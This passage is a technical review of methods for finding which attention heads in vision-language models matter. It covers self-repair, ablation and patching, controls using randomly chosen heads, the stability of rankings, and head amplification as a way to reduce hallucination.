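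The two measures of importance disagreed. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its direct contribution and might also disrupt later layers.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect in single heads, using ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. On a million tokens of text, many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B showed partial self-repair, and the same pattern appeared in other models.

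The amount that later layers restored varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it was close to zero, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the correct token's logit rose when the head was removed. Researchers therefore can't correct an ablation result for a single answer by assuming that later layers restore a fixed share of the loss, such as 70%.

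Part of the repair needs no backup head. Before the output layer, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. With no other components reacting, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

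where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it makes $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% rescaling hides more than half of the loss. If the ratio is 1.05, the logit rises by 0.225, although the head was helping.

Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. The rescaling also depends on how the head is removed. For one head in a small model, on the tokens where its direct contribution was largest, the stream shrank for 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation is therefore the most likely of the three to make a helpful head look harmful through rescaling.

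The gradient used in a contribution map passes through the later layers and the normalisation step, so the map already reflects any compensation they make when a head is weakened slightly. It cannot show how they would respond if the head were switched off completely.

### Fitting a line to thousands of random removals

Kim and colleagues dealt with redundancy by removing many heads at once. They asked ten VLMs from four families "What is the main object in the image?" and analysed 200 COCO photographs whose main object the models had named correctly. They removed a head by replacing its image keys and values with averages, as described above, so the experiment tests only what heads read directly from the image.

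The researchers first removed heads one at a time. In 80% of cases, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the logit. They suggest that the information is spread over many heads, and that self-repair may hide some of the effects.

For each photograph, they then made 10,000 random selections of 75% of the heads, removed each selection and recorded the logit of the right answer. They rescaled it so that $\pi = 1$ with all heads intact and $\pi = 0$ with all heads removed. A linear regression on 80% of these runs gave each head a score:

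$$\hat{\pi}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\theta} + b.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ has a 1 for each head that is on and a 0 for each head that is off, and $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ contains the scores. On the remaining 20% of runs, the average $R^2$ was between 0.77 and 0.92, depending on the model. A sum of head scores can therefore predict the logit quite well, even though the network has many nonlinear steps.

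However, the regression is fitted to models with most heads switched off, and the scores depend on how many are off. If the two redundant heads in the earlier example are each on for only a quarter of the time, the regression gives each of them 3 instead of 2, and $R^2$ rises from 0.67 to 0.86. But it predicts a margin of 6.25 with both heads on, when the true value is 4, so a high $R^2$ in this setting does not mean that the scores describe the intact model equally well. Kim and colleagues removed so many heads because selecting more than 50% of heads for removal gave better rankings.

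They tested the rankings with two scores. Faithfulness is the value of $\pi$ when only the selected heads are running, and ideally equals 1. Completeness is the value of $\pi$ when the selected heads are removed, and ideally equals 0. The best ranking needs the fewest heads to push faithfulness above 0.8 or completeness below 0.2. The regression needed the fewest heads on both scores.

Completeness required many more heads than faithfulness, and the gap grew with model size. The example with two heads shows why this suggests redundancy. Head 1 alone produces the whole margin, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1. When head 1 is removed, head 2 still produces the whole margin, so head 1's completeness score is also 1, the worst possible value. Only the two heads together pass both tests. A small group of heads that can reproduce an answer may therefore be one of several such groups in the model.

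The important heads were mostly in the middle to later layers, and their scores did not correlate significantly with attention to the image. In the LLaVA models, early heads attended strongly to the image but had little importance, which counts against a rule that looks for perception heads only in early layers. Some heads were important for nearly every photograph, and others only for certain kinds of object. The scores changed little when the question was reworded. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, average similarities were at least 0.91 for nine alternative wordings, where 1 means identical proportions.

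Kim and colleagues also found that image information went mostly to the end of the prompt, to the word "ASSISTANT" and the colon after it, rather than to the words of the question. When only those positions could receive image information, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 98% of the logit that its most important heads produced. The equivalent figure for InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B was 82%.

The study is a limited guide to hallucination because naming one object requires no reasoning and every answer was correct. The method also gives little credit to heads that pick up visual information from text positions, where earlier heads have put it, so it could not test most of what Lu and colleagues call reasoning heads. It is also slow, taking about 0.81 hours per photograph on a graphics processor, or roughly 160 hours for all 200.

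### Restoring a head instead of removing it

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, came to almost the opposite conclusion about redundancy. They tested InternVL3.5-8B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 on naming the objects in a picture and drawing a box around one of them. They also used COCO, but first corrected its labels, partly because some objects were missing. Yang and colleagues' scoring would count a correct mention of an unlabelled object as a hallucination.

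For each picture, they made a copy in which an image-editing model had painted over the object. They kept only pairs for which the VLMs recognised the object in the original and did not report it in the copy, so a model could not succeed by guessing from the background. They then ran the copy, replaced one head's output with its output on the original, and measured how much of the right answer came back:

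$$\mathrm{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{copy}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{copy}} - P_{\text{original}}}.$$

$P$ is perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the right answer a lower probability. If $P$ is 9 for the copy, 3 for the original and 6 after patching, the mediation fraction (MF) is 0.5.

Across 50 pictures, only a few heads had large fractions. Most of these heads were in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and 16 to 22 in InternVL. The top ten heads for naming and the top ten for drawing boxes shared only two heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Some fractions were negative, especially in InternVL, which means restoring those heads made the right answer less likely.

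As a check, the researchers set growing numbers of heads to zero. Removing the heads with the highest fractions damaged box-drawing much more than removing heads with fractions near zero. Removing the heads for naming also damaged box-drawing, which fits the researchers' view that the model first identifies an object and then locates it. The comparison heads came largely from other layers, though, so depth could explain part of the difference.

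Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that these models use "low-redundancy pathways". A high mediation fraction can't establish that, because restoring a redundant head can also produce one. In the two-head example, restoring either head when neither is running raises the margin from 0 to 4. Each head therefore gets a fraction of 1, although removing either one from the intact model wouldn't change the margin. The opposite problem arises when two heads work only as a pair. Restoring one alone has no effect, so both score zero even though the answer needs both.

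Two of the study's other results suggest that the models do have some redundancy. Blocking attention to the object in several neighbouring layers did more damage than blocking it in single layers, especially to naming. Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer that the model accumulates information about the object over several layers. The second result comes from InternVL, which receives each picture as a small overview and as detailed tiles. Replacing the object's tokens with an average image token lowered naming accuracy by 9.5 percentage points when done only in the overview, 6.6 when done only in the tiles, and 50.1 when done in both. This is what one would expect if either view were usually enough by itself, though the researchers call it synergy. The experiment changed tokens rather than heads, so it does not settle whether heads are redundant.

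The disagreement with Kim and colleagues comes partly from the studies using different tests. Restoring a head tests whether its output is enough to bring the answer back, while removing it tests whether the answer depends on it. Both studies include LLaVA-1.5-7B, so researchers could run both tests on the same pictures to see which high-fraction heads the model can do without.

### When removing heads raises the score

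In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) removed the PaliGemma-3B heads that attended most to the image. They used another VLM to judge the results on question answering and captioning.

| Heads removed | Questions answered correctly | Captions judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 83% |
| 5 | 72% | 81% |
| 10 | 72% | 78% |
| 20 | 68% | 66% |

The paper concludes that removing the top vision heads measurably reduces accuracy. This holds for the captions but not for the questions, where accuracy rose to 72% and then returned to its starting level.

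The rise may be due to chance. The study used 100 to 200 samples, so four percentage points is four to eight answers. Its standard question, "How many objects are in the image?", often has no single right answer, which could make the judge's verdicts unreliable. The 17-point fall in caption accuracy is less likely to be chance. But Shanbhag and colleagues report no results for randomly chosen heads, so removing any 20 heads might have had the same effect.

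If the rise is real, some of the removed heads may have worked against the right answer, like the "cancellers" in the rule-learning study described earlier. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) treats such heads as common in CLIP, a widely used family of image encoders, and removes 31% to 40% of all heads to improve the model's image representations. It is also possible that other heads took over or that rescaling strengthened the correct answer.

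Shanbhag and colleagues may also have removed the wrong heads. They chose the heads that attended most to the image, but attention did not predict importance in any of the ten models that Kim and colleagues tested. A flat score after removing those heads therefore does not show that PaliGemma answered without using the image, because the heads that supplied the visual information may not have been among those removed.

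## Selected heads tested against randomly chosen heads

A drop in accuracy after removing 20 selected heads from a model proves little if removing any 20 heads would have the same effect. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, compared random heads with heads selected by their attention to the image. They re-examined two kinds that other groups had described earlier in 2026, gaze heads and visual retrieval heads. Cutting some of the selected sets off from the image hurt the model far more than doing the same to random sets. But when Kadir and Sonntag forced heads to attend to a chosen part of the picture, random heads changed the answer about as well as selected ones.

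### Gaze heads

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, looked for heads whose attention moves to whatever part of a picture the model is describing. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six comic panels and asked about each panel in turn. A head's gaze score is

$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k},$$

where $A_{k,k}$ is the attention that the last token of the prompt puts on panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$, averaged over 500 strips. A head that always puts all its attention on panel 3 scores 1/6, while one that follows the question perfectly scores 1. Gandikota and Bau kept the 100 highest-scoring heads, most of them in layers 20 to 28. When the model narrated a whole strip, these heads' attention moved from panel to panel in step with the text.

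They then forced the 100 heads to attend to one panel and asked the model a general question about the strip's main action. A second language model judged which panel the answer described. The answer described the chosen panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 14.6% when they forced 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35 and 16.7% by guessing. Forcing all 1,152 heads produced nonsense. The method also worked on ordinary photographs, where the answer named the target object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for other heads. The method was much weaker in the LLaVA models.

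The control result depends heavily on where the random heads come from. When Gandikota and Bau drew them from the half of the model with the lowest gaze scores, the answer matched the chosen panel 38.6% of the time. So heads that hardly follow the question can still redirect many answers.

It is also unclear whether the judge could mark an answer as junk. The instructions printed in the paper allow this and count it as a miss, but Kadir and Sonntag describe the judge in the released code as one that must always pick a panel. Under the printed rule, a low score for random heads could mean either that they failed to redirect the answer or that they garbled it.

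### Visual retrieval heads

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, asked VLMs to draw a box around an object described in words. (This is not the group that studied pointer and writer heads.) They scored each head by how much of its attention fell inside the correct box while the model wrote its answer, averaged over 200 examples. Then they set the outputs of the 20 highest-scoring heads to zero. The table shows the percentage of correct boxes on RefCOCO, a standard test of this skill.

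| Model | Intact | 20 random heads removed | Top 20 heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 86.1 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 91.1 | 20.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 92.5 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 32.1 |

Seven other models showed the same pattern. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the researchers sorted the failures by type, most boxes were still correctly written but in the wrong place, so the model could still produce valid output. The same heads mattered for other tasks too. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing them lowered accuracy on a counting test from 88.4% to 74.5%, whereas accuracy was 89.6% after removing random heads.

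These heads don't fit Lu and colleagues' labels well. All 20 heads for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are in layers 14 to 19, well past the layer-7 limit for perception heads in its fine-tuned relative Ocean-R1. Unless fine-tuning moved this ability to much earlier layers, Lu and colleagues' rule excludes the heads that are most important for finding an object.

Kadir and Sonntag object that a drop in accuracy cannot distinguish heads that carry the evidence needed to answer a particular question from heads that matter for everything the model does. They also point out that both studies compared their selected heads with only one randomly chosen set of heads.

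### Twelve ways to choose 100 heads

Both studies rank heads with a score of the same general form. For one head and $n$ examples, Kadir and Sonntag's version amounts to

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{examples}}\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i\in Q} r_i, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j\in T} a_{ij}.$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight from position $i$ to token $j$. In each example, $T$ is the set of image tokens in the region that the question is about, and $Q$ is the set of positions from which the researchers read the attention. The score involves three choices:

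- **Query.** An ordinal query asks about a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?"). A referring query names an object ("Find the truck.").
- **Reading position.** $Q$ can be the last token of the prompt, the words of the question, or the tokens of the model's answer.
- **Images.** The strips contain either six comic panels or six COCO photographs.

All the combinations make 12 settings. Gaze heads are found with ordinal queries on comics, with attention read from the last token. Visual retrieval heads are found with referring queries, with attention read from the question's words or, in the version Park and colleagues preferred, from the answer.

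Kadir and Sonntag took the top 100 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B in each setting and counted how many stayed on the list when one choice changed.

| What changed | Median heads shared, out of 100 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (two halves of the same data) | – | 96–99 |
| Images | 84 | 78–91 |
| Query | 55 | 35–79 |
| Reading position | 49 | 36–79 |

Two unrelated lists of this length would share about nine heads, so even the most different settings agree to some extent. Each median comes from only four to eight pairs of settings. Still, the first row shows that a ranking can be almost perfectly repeatable on new data and yet lose half its heads when the researcher reads the attention from another position.

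The lists that Park and colleagues published also suggest that the images matter little. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 17 to 20 of the top 20 heads for RefCOCO are also in the top 20 for each of their four other datasets.

### Masking, steering and matched controls

Kadir and Sonntag put all 12 sets through two tests. The first, the Necessity Contrast Score (NCS), measures how much the model needs the heads' access to the image. The model sees a photograph and answers "Which of the following is shown in this image?" by choosing one of four letters. The researchers mask the image for the chosen heads and record how far the probability of the right letter falls. They repeat this with a photograph that shows none of the options and subtract:

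$$\mathrm{NCS} = \big(P_{\text{intact}} - P_{\text{masked}}\big)_{\text{matching photo}} - \big(P_{\text{intact}} - P_{\text{masked}}\big)_{\text{other photo}} .$$

In one run, masking lowered the probability from 0.995 to 0.883 on matching photographs and raised it from 0.217 to 0.230 on the others, a combined change of $0.112 + 0.013 = 0.125$.

The subtraction is meant to remove general damage, but it removes very little because the model already performs close to chance on the second photograph. Kadir and Sonntag acknowledge this and check for general damage separately. They mask the image for sets of heads where they expect masking to be disruptive, including attention sinks, three whole layers, and 400 random heads. None of these sets scores above 0.025.

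The second test is the Contrastive Evidence-Region Steering score (CERS). Four photographs form a two-by-two grid, and each answer letter belongs to one cell. To steer a head towards a cell, the researchers add a number $\beta$ to its attention scores for that cell's tokens and subtract $\beta$ from its scores for the rest of the image, before the softmax. If $c$ is the correct letter and $d$ a wrong one, then

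$$\mathrm{CERS} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(c \mid \text{steer to } c\text{'s cell}) - P(c \mid \text{steer to } d\text{'s cell})\big].$$

If the correct letter has a probability of 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, the score is 0.4.

Each selected set is compared with random sets of heads matched by layer. If a selected set has 12 heads in layer 21, every random set also has 12 heads from layer 21, none of them from the selected set. Visual heads cluster in the middle layers, so if the random heads were drawn from the whole model, any difference could come from depth alone. Several of the experiments described earlier may have this problem.

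The number of random sets limits how small the p-value can be. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high as the selected set, the p-value is $(b+1)/(R+1)$. With 20 random sets it cannot go below 0.048, which is too high to be significant after correcting for 12 comparisons. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 250 random sets for the two most promising settings.

The table shows the results for sets found with comics and with photographs, in that order. The random sets' average masking scores were all within 0.004 of zero.

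| Query and reading position | Masking (NCS) | Steering (CERS) | Steering, average of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, last token | −0.009, −0.002 | −0.003, 0.159 | −0.039, 0.092 |
| Ordinal, answer | 0.017, 0.038 | 0.033, 0.073 | −0.079, 0.025 |
| Ordinal, question | 0.043, 0.036 | 0.139, 0.169 | 0.061, −0.056 |
| Referring, last token | 0.002, −0.002 | −0.303, −0.132 | 0.303, 0.257 |
| Referring, answer | 0.030, 0.010 | 0.078, 0.102 | 0.173, 0.084 |
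| Referring, question | 0.116, 0.126 | 0.173, 0.148 | −0.086, 0.147 |

### Which heads the model needs

The two sets in the last row beat all 250 of their random sets, by 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations. The ordinal sets read from the question's words also beat all 20 of their random sets, but 20 draws were too few for them to pass the corrected threshold. The four sets read from the last token, including the one chosen in the same way as gaze heads, had no measurable effect.

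Kadir and Sonntag also tested the 100 heads with the most attention on the image, regardless of the question. These heads scored −0.002, no better than random heads, so a large share of attention on the image was not enough to make a set of heads necessary. This is the study's most relevant result for perception heads, although Lu and colleagues apply that label only to heads in early layers.

The question's words matter partly because the model seems to collect what it needs from the image while processing the question and the options, before it answers with a single letter. Heads that read the image at the last token therefore add little. Masking the selected heads only at the text tokens after the image, excluding the last token, gave a score of 0.140, while masking them only at the last token gave 0.000.

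Which heads matter most can depend on the task. When Park and colleagues removed 20 heads from Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy at drawing boxes fell to 20.4% if they had chosen the heads by attention from the answer, but only to 51.1% if they had used attention from the prompt. A box has several coordinates, so the model may need to use the image as it writes them. With 50 heads removed, the order reversed, and accuracy was 9.3% for heads chosen from the answer and 7.2% for those chosen from the prompt.

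Masking the set still leaves the right answer with a probability of 0.88, so "necessary" is also a strong word for it. The photographs are easy to recognise, and other heads can evidently supply much of the same information. Kadir and Sonntag found larger effects when they used a grid of photographs and hid either the relevant photograph or another one from the selected heads. The sets of heads read from the question or the answer accounted for 25% to 53% of the largest possible effect, while those read from the last token accounted for at most 1%.

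The result partly carries over to other models. The set of heads selected using referring queries and the question's words scored 0.054 in Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.029 in Qwen2-VL-7B, higher than all 20 random sets in each model. But in Qwen2-VL-7B, a last-token set scored almost as high, at 0.024. On a different collection of benchmarks, the last-token set in Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.223, about the same as the sets from the other two reading positions.

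### Why random heads can steer

No selected set steered significantly better than its random sets (lowest p = 0.14). Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, even though the sets for a given setting had the same number of heads in every layer. How much attention the random heads normally gave to the image explained only 3% of the variation.

With a spread this wide, one random draw can make almost any selected set look effective or useless. The problem is much smaller for masking, where the 250 random scores had a standard deviation of 0.007. Kadir and Sonntag's criticism of single draws therefore weakens the steering evidence for gaze heads more than the masking evidence for visual retrieval heads. Park and colleagues removed the heads' whole output rather than only their access to the image, so their random scores might vary more. Even so, a gap of 70 points is unlikely to be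 due to chance.

The strength of the steering may explain this. Kadir and Sonntag used $\beta = 10{,}000$, the default in the code for gaze heads. After the softmax, a bonus of this size puts all of a head's attention on the chosen cell, leaving none for the rest of the image or for the text, even though the text's scores haven't changed. A head that normally ignores the image then copies from a single photograph, as a selected head does under the same steering.

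A smaller $\beta$ preserves differences between heads. Suppose one head gives 20% of its attention to the image and another gives 4%, in both cases spread evenly over the four cells. With $\beta = 3$, the chosen cell's weight grows about 20-fold before the softmax normalizes the weights, so the first head puts 51% of its attention on that cell and the second puts 17%. With $\beta = 10{,}000$, both put virtually 100% there.

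Kadir and Sonntag tried weaker steering in a small pilot with 200 questions and five random sets per setting. At $\beta = 3$, the set from referring queries scored 0.869, against an average of −0.103 for its random sets. The set from the question's words scored 0.789 against 0.204, and the comics version of the gaze-head set scored 0.308 against −0.134. Each of these three sets beat all five of its random sets, but the photograph version of the gaze-head set did not. With only five random sets, the p-value cannot be below 1/6, so the pilot is a reason to repeat the experiment at this strength with more random sets.

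Gandikota and Bau had already varied the strength and found that gaze heads had a clear advantage over random heads at every setting. Gaze heads redirected 33.2% of answers at a strength of 1, 79.8% at 10 and 83.1% at 10,000, while random heads never exceeded 15.2%. But Gandikota and Bau asked an open question and judged the written answer, whereas the other study measured the probability of a letter. Random heads that garble a description would count as failures in the first study but could still shift the letter's probability in the second. The 83.1% may well be accurate, but the random control is too limited to show that only gaze heads can redirect answers.

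Neither group seems to have published a direct reply by early December 2026, but the Gaze Heads group used stricter controls in a November paper, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026). They showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of panels, with a shape and a letter in each panel, and asked for the letter inside a named shape. They ranked heads by activation patching instead of attention, and used separate examples for ranking the heads, choosing how many to keep, and testing them. Patching 16 heads in layers 15 to 21 changed the answer to the predicted letter in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for the same number of random heads from the same layers.

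Patching uses outputs the heads really produced, so it avoids the extreme attention patterns that strong steering causes. That may be why the random heads had so little effect. Gandikota and colleagues also report that heads chosen by their causal effect worked better than heads chosen by attention.

### From attention scores to gradients

Kadir and Sonntag did not test gradient scores, so their results are not direct evidence about the bright cells of a contribution map. The choice of reading position also has no exact counterpart in the map, because each cell sums a head's effects over all positions. The closest equivalent is the choice of target word.

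The same comparison can be applied to contribution maps without changes. A researcher could take the 20 highest-scoring heads on a map, draw a few hundred random sets with the same number of heads per layer, and remove each set in turn. If removing the highest-scoring heads does no more damage than removing the random sets, the map does not identify anything specific to that answer. Matching the number of heads per layer would also control for gradients being larger in some layers than in others.

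*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) ranks a multimodal model's heads with a gradient-based score and compares the top heads with the bottom ones. The bottom heads mostly fail to pick out relevant parts of the picture. They are a weaker control than typical heads from the same layers because they are easier to outperform.

### How stable gradient-based rankings are

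A ranking can pass a test against randomly chosen heads on one prompt and change on the next. The most direct evidence comes from text-only models and mostly concerns connections between components, not whole heads. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average, so estimation error doesn't explain all of the variation. With gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

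They then averaged the scores over whole datasets, kept the top connections, and repeated the process on resampled data. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either list. The index averaged 0.561, which means that two lists of equal length would share about 72% of their entries. The equivalent figure for Kadir and Sonntag's split halves would be at least 0.92, although long lists of heads and short lists of connections are hard to compare. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a result stable.

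Technical settings mattered even more. When the researchers changed how they combined scores and replaced activations in one small Llama model, the overlap with the typical result was only 0.086.

The wording of a prompt can also change the result completely. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, scored GPT-2 small's connections separately for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether a verb agrees with its subject. Of these studies, this is the closest to a contribution map because it scores single prompts. The prompts' sentence patterns fell into two groups, and important connections overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, an edit based on connections found with one prompt should have encouraged plural verbs, but it encouraged singular verbs on another prompt.

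Méloux and colleagues found paraphrasing less harmful, with an average Jaccard index of 0.799, but they averaged over many prompts before comparing. In VLMs, Kim and colleagues' regression scores barely changed when they reworded the question, but those scores came from thousands of removals per photograph. Scores from a single gradient could be less stable.

The top of a gradient ranking is more reliable than the lower ranks, at least for scores averaged over many prompts. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares gradient estimates with full patching for the heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads and 91% of the top 150, but the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports rank agreements (Kendall's tau) from 0.35 to 0.72, meaning that the methods put between about 68% and 86% of pairs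 of heads in the same order. One head ranked 7th by patching but 27th by gradient.

The selected heads can differ between questions even without gradient error. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), selections based on patching included 89 to 99 different heads across 32 questions, while random selections included 175 to 186. Patching therefore repeated heads more often than random selection did, but it did not choose the same group for every question.

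Lists of heads are also tied to a particular trained model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that when a small language model is retrained from scratch, the best match for a middle-layer head may be in a different layer. But models that share a language backbone can have similar lists. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B both build on Qwen3-8B, and 18 of their top 20 visual retrieval heads for RefCOCO have the same layer and head numbers.

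Méloux, Wu and their colleagues used tasks that involve a single next word, so their results don't measure how much a ranking changes from word to word within one answer. This matters when a hallucination spans a whole sentence. Anyone with the code could check this by mapping each word of the sentence, repeating the mapping with a reworded question, and counting how many of the 20 brightest heads stay the same.

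## Whether accuracy gains from amplifying heads confirm the labels

Lu and colleagues found that amplifying the labelled heads makes models more accurate. They did not compare these heads with random ones. The accuracy results are good, but the paper doesn't provide the evidence needed to conclude from them that the heads perceive and reason.

### How the amplification works

At each step, the method computes every head's visual attention ratio, labels heads by the rule described earlier, and multiplies the outputs of labelled heads by fixed gains. The gains for perception and reasoning heads are 1.16 and 1.30 in Ocean-R1, 1.20 and 1.30 in R1-Onevision, and 1.20 and 1.40 in Kimi-VL. Unlabelled heads keep a gain of 1.

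The multiplication comes before the output projection, which is linear, so the layer's output becomes

$$Y_{\text{new}} = Y + \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{labelled}} (g_h - 1)\,O^{(h)}W_O^{(h)} .$$

In Ocean-R1, amplification increases each perception head's output by 16% and each reasoning head's output by 30%. The attention weights in the same layer don't change.

The labels don't depend on the contribution map, so the accuracy gains are no evidence that the map's scores are right. Researchers could test the scores by measuring how much amplification changes the loss on a few hundred questions. If the scores are right, the change should be, to a first approximation, the sum of $(g_h-1)S_h$ over the labelled heads.

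### Accuracy and cost

The table shows accuracy before and after amplification. MathVista contains mathematics problems with charts and diagrams, MMStar contains questions that people checked to make sure answering them requires the image, and CLEVR contains questions about pictures of simple shapes.

| Benchmark | Kimi-VL | Ocean-R1 | R1-Onevision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 63.5 → 69.8 | 54.6 → 59.3 | 59.9 → 60.1 |
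| MathVision | 56.2 → 60.5 | 20.1 → 26.0 | 33.5 → 39.1 |
| HallusionBench | 64.8 → 68.2 | 49.4 → 53.6 | 58.3 → 60.8 |
| MMStar | 59.8 → 66.5 | 45.2 → 50.8 | 56.3 → 58.0 |
| SEED-Bench | 66.3 → 69.7 | 59.8 → 66.5 | 68.5 → 69.5 |
| CLEVR | 76.8 → 81.7 | 38.3 → 43.0 | 48.0 → 62.8 |

All 18 scores rose. Lu and colleagues report an average gain of 4.2 percentage points on five benchmarks in the conference abstract, which matches the first five rows. The earlier version, *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Reasoning via Functional Attention Control*, also includes CLEVR, which raises the average to 4.8. The largest gain, almost 15 points, is on CLEVR. The smallest, 0.17 points for R1-Onevision on MathVista, is far below the margins of 1.1 and 1.5 points listed with the two scores.

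The paper compares the method with three others that also need no retraining. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) favours words that are more likely when the model is given the real image than when it is given a distorted one. AGLA adds a second copy of the image that highlights the parts relevant to the question. CLIP-Guided Decoding (CGD) uses a separate image-and-text model to choose between candidate sentences. The paper's scores on the five benchmarks give an average change of +1.2 points for AGLA, +0.2 for VCD and −11.2 for CGD.

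CGD's poor result may be due more to the benchmarks than to the method, since its known successes are in captioning. AGLA is the more useful comparison. It improved most scores in Kimi-VL and Ocean-R1 but lowered all three HallusionBench scores. It also slightly beat amplification for R1-Onevision on MathVista.

Amplification also increased the time per batch by only 0% to 5%, compared with 5% to 67% for AGLA and 258% to 624% for CGD. Such a small increase for amplification makes it unlikely that the amplified models did better just by writing much longer answers.

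### Amplifying one group at a time

If the labels are right, amplifying only the perception heads should help most with visual questions, and amplifying only the reasoning heads with mathematics. Lu and colleagues tested both and describe the results as broadly following this pattern, with exceptions, but the averages don't follow it. The table shows the gain in percentage points, averaged across the three models, for the two benchmarks the paper classes as mathematics (MathVista and MathVision) and the two it classes as visual reasoning (HallusionBench and CLEVR).

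| Heads amplified | Mathematics | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Perception only | +2.4 | +1.7 |
| Reasoning only | +2.6 | +3.7 |
| Both | +4.5 | +5.8 |

Amplifying perception heads raised accuracy more on mathematics than on visual questions, while amplifying reasoning heads did the reverse. Each average covers only six scores, and R1-Onevision's 8-point gain on CLEVR accounts for much of the reasoning heads' 3.7-point average gain on visual questions. But reasoning heads also gained more on the other visual benchmark, at 2.2 points against 0.7 for perception heads.

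This doesn't show that the labels are backwards, because the benchmarks mix perception with reasoning. A geometry problem requires a model to read a diagram, and a CLEVR question may require it to count and compare. A better test would ask two questions about each picture, such as what colour the bus is and whether the bus is the same colour as the car behind the tree. If the labels are right, amplifying perception heads should help about equally with both questions, while amplifying reasoning heads should help mainly with the second.

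Individual results are just as hard to reconcile with the labels. On MathVision, Kimi-VL scored 62.84% with only its reasoning heads amplified, but 60.54% with its perception heads amplified as well. Amplifying one group alone beat amplifying both in five of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. In Ocean-R1, amplifying only the perception heads lowered accuracy on HallusionBench by 1.3 points, although many of that benchmark's questions test whether a model reads an image correctly.

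The strangest results are R1-Onevision's on MathVision, where amplifying perception heads alone raised accuracy by 0.36 points and amplifying reasoning heads alone lowered it by 3.91. If the effects added up, amplifying both would have lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points, but it raised accuracy by 5.58. Lu and colleagues conclude that hallucination comes from an interaction between perception and reasoning. That is possible, but interactions are common in a network with nonlinear layers, and two arbitrary groups of heads might interact just as strongly.

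The comparison is also biased towards amplifying both groups, because the single-group runs kept the settings chosen for the full method. When only the reasoning heads are amplified, the best gain for them might not be 1.3.

### From a gain to a function

Even a clean split between visual and mathematical questions wouldn't show that the labelled heads were special. To infer a head's function from the effect of amplifying it, we need to know what happens when we amplify other heads by the same amount. Lu and colleagues report no run with randomly chosen heads, so we can't tell from their results whether amplifying other heads would have helped as much.

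Their own argument for the method makes this gap more important. They define the usefulness $u_h$ of a head as how far its output points in a direction that helps with the task. Ignoring normalisation, gains of $\gamma_h$ change the model's total progress in that direction by

$$\Delta \approx \sum_h (\gamma_h - 1)\,u_h .$$

They use this formula to argue against turning any heads *down*. They assume that the remaining heads are, on average, harmless or slightly useful, so weakening them would lose something. But the same assumption implies that turning those heads *up* would on average do no harm and might help. If 50 random heads have an average usefulness of 0.02, a gain of 1.3 adds $0.3 \times 50 \times 0.02 = 0.3$. Amplifying the labelled heads would have to add more than this to show that the labels identify heads that are more useful than random ones.

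The formula also can't prove that amplifying the labelled heads helps. $\Delta$ is positive only if those heads' total usefulness is positive. The assumption about the other heads doesn't guarantee this, so the benchmark scores are the only evidence of whether amplification helps.

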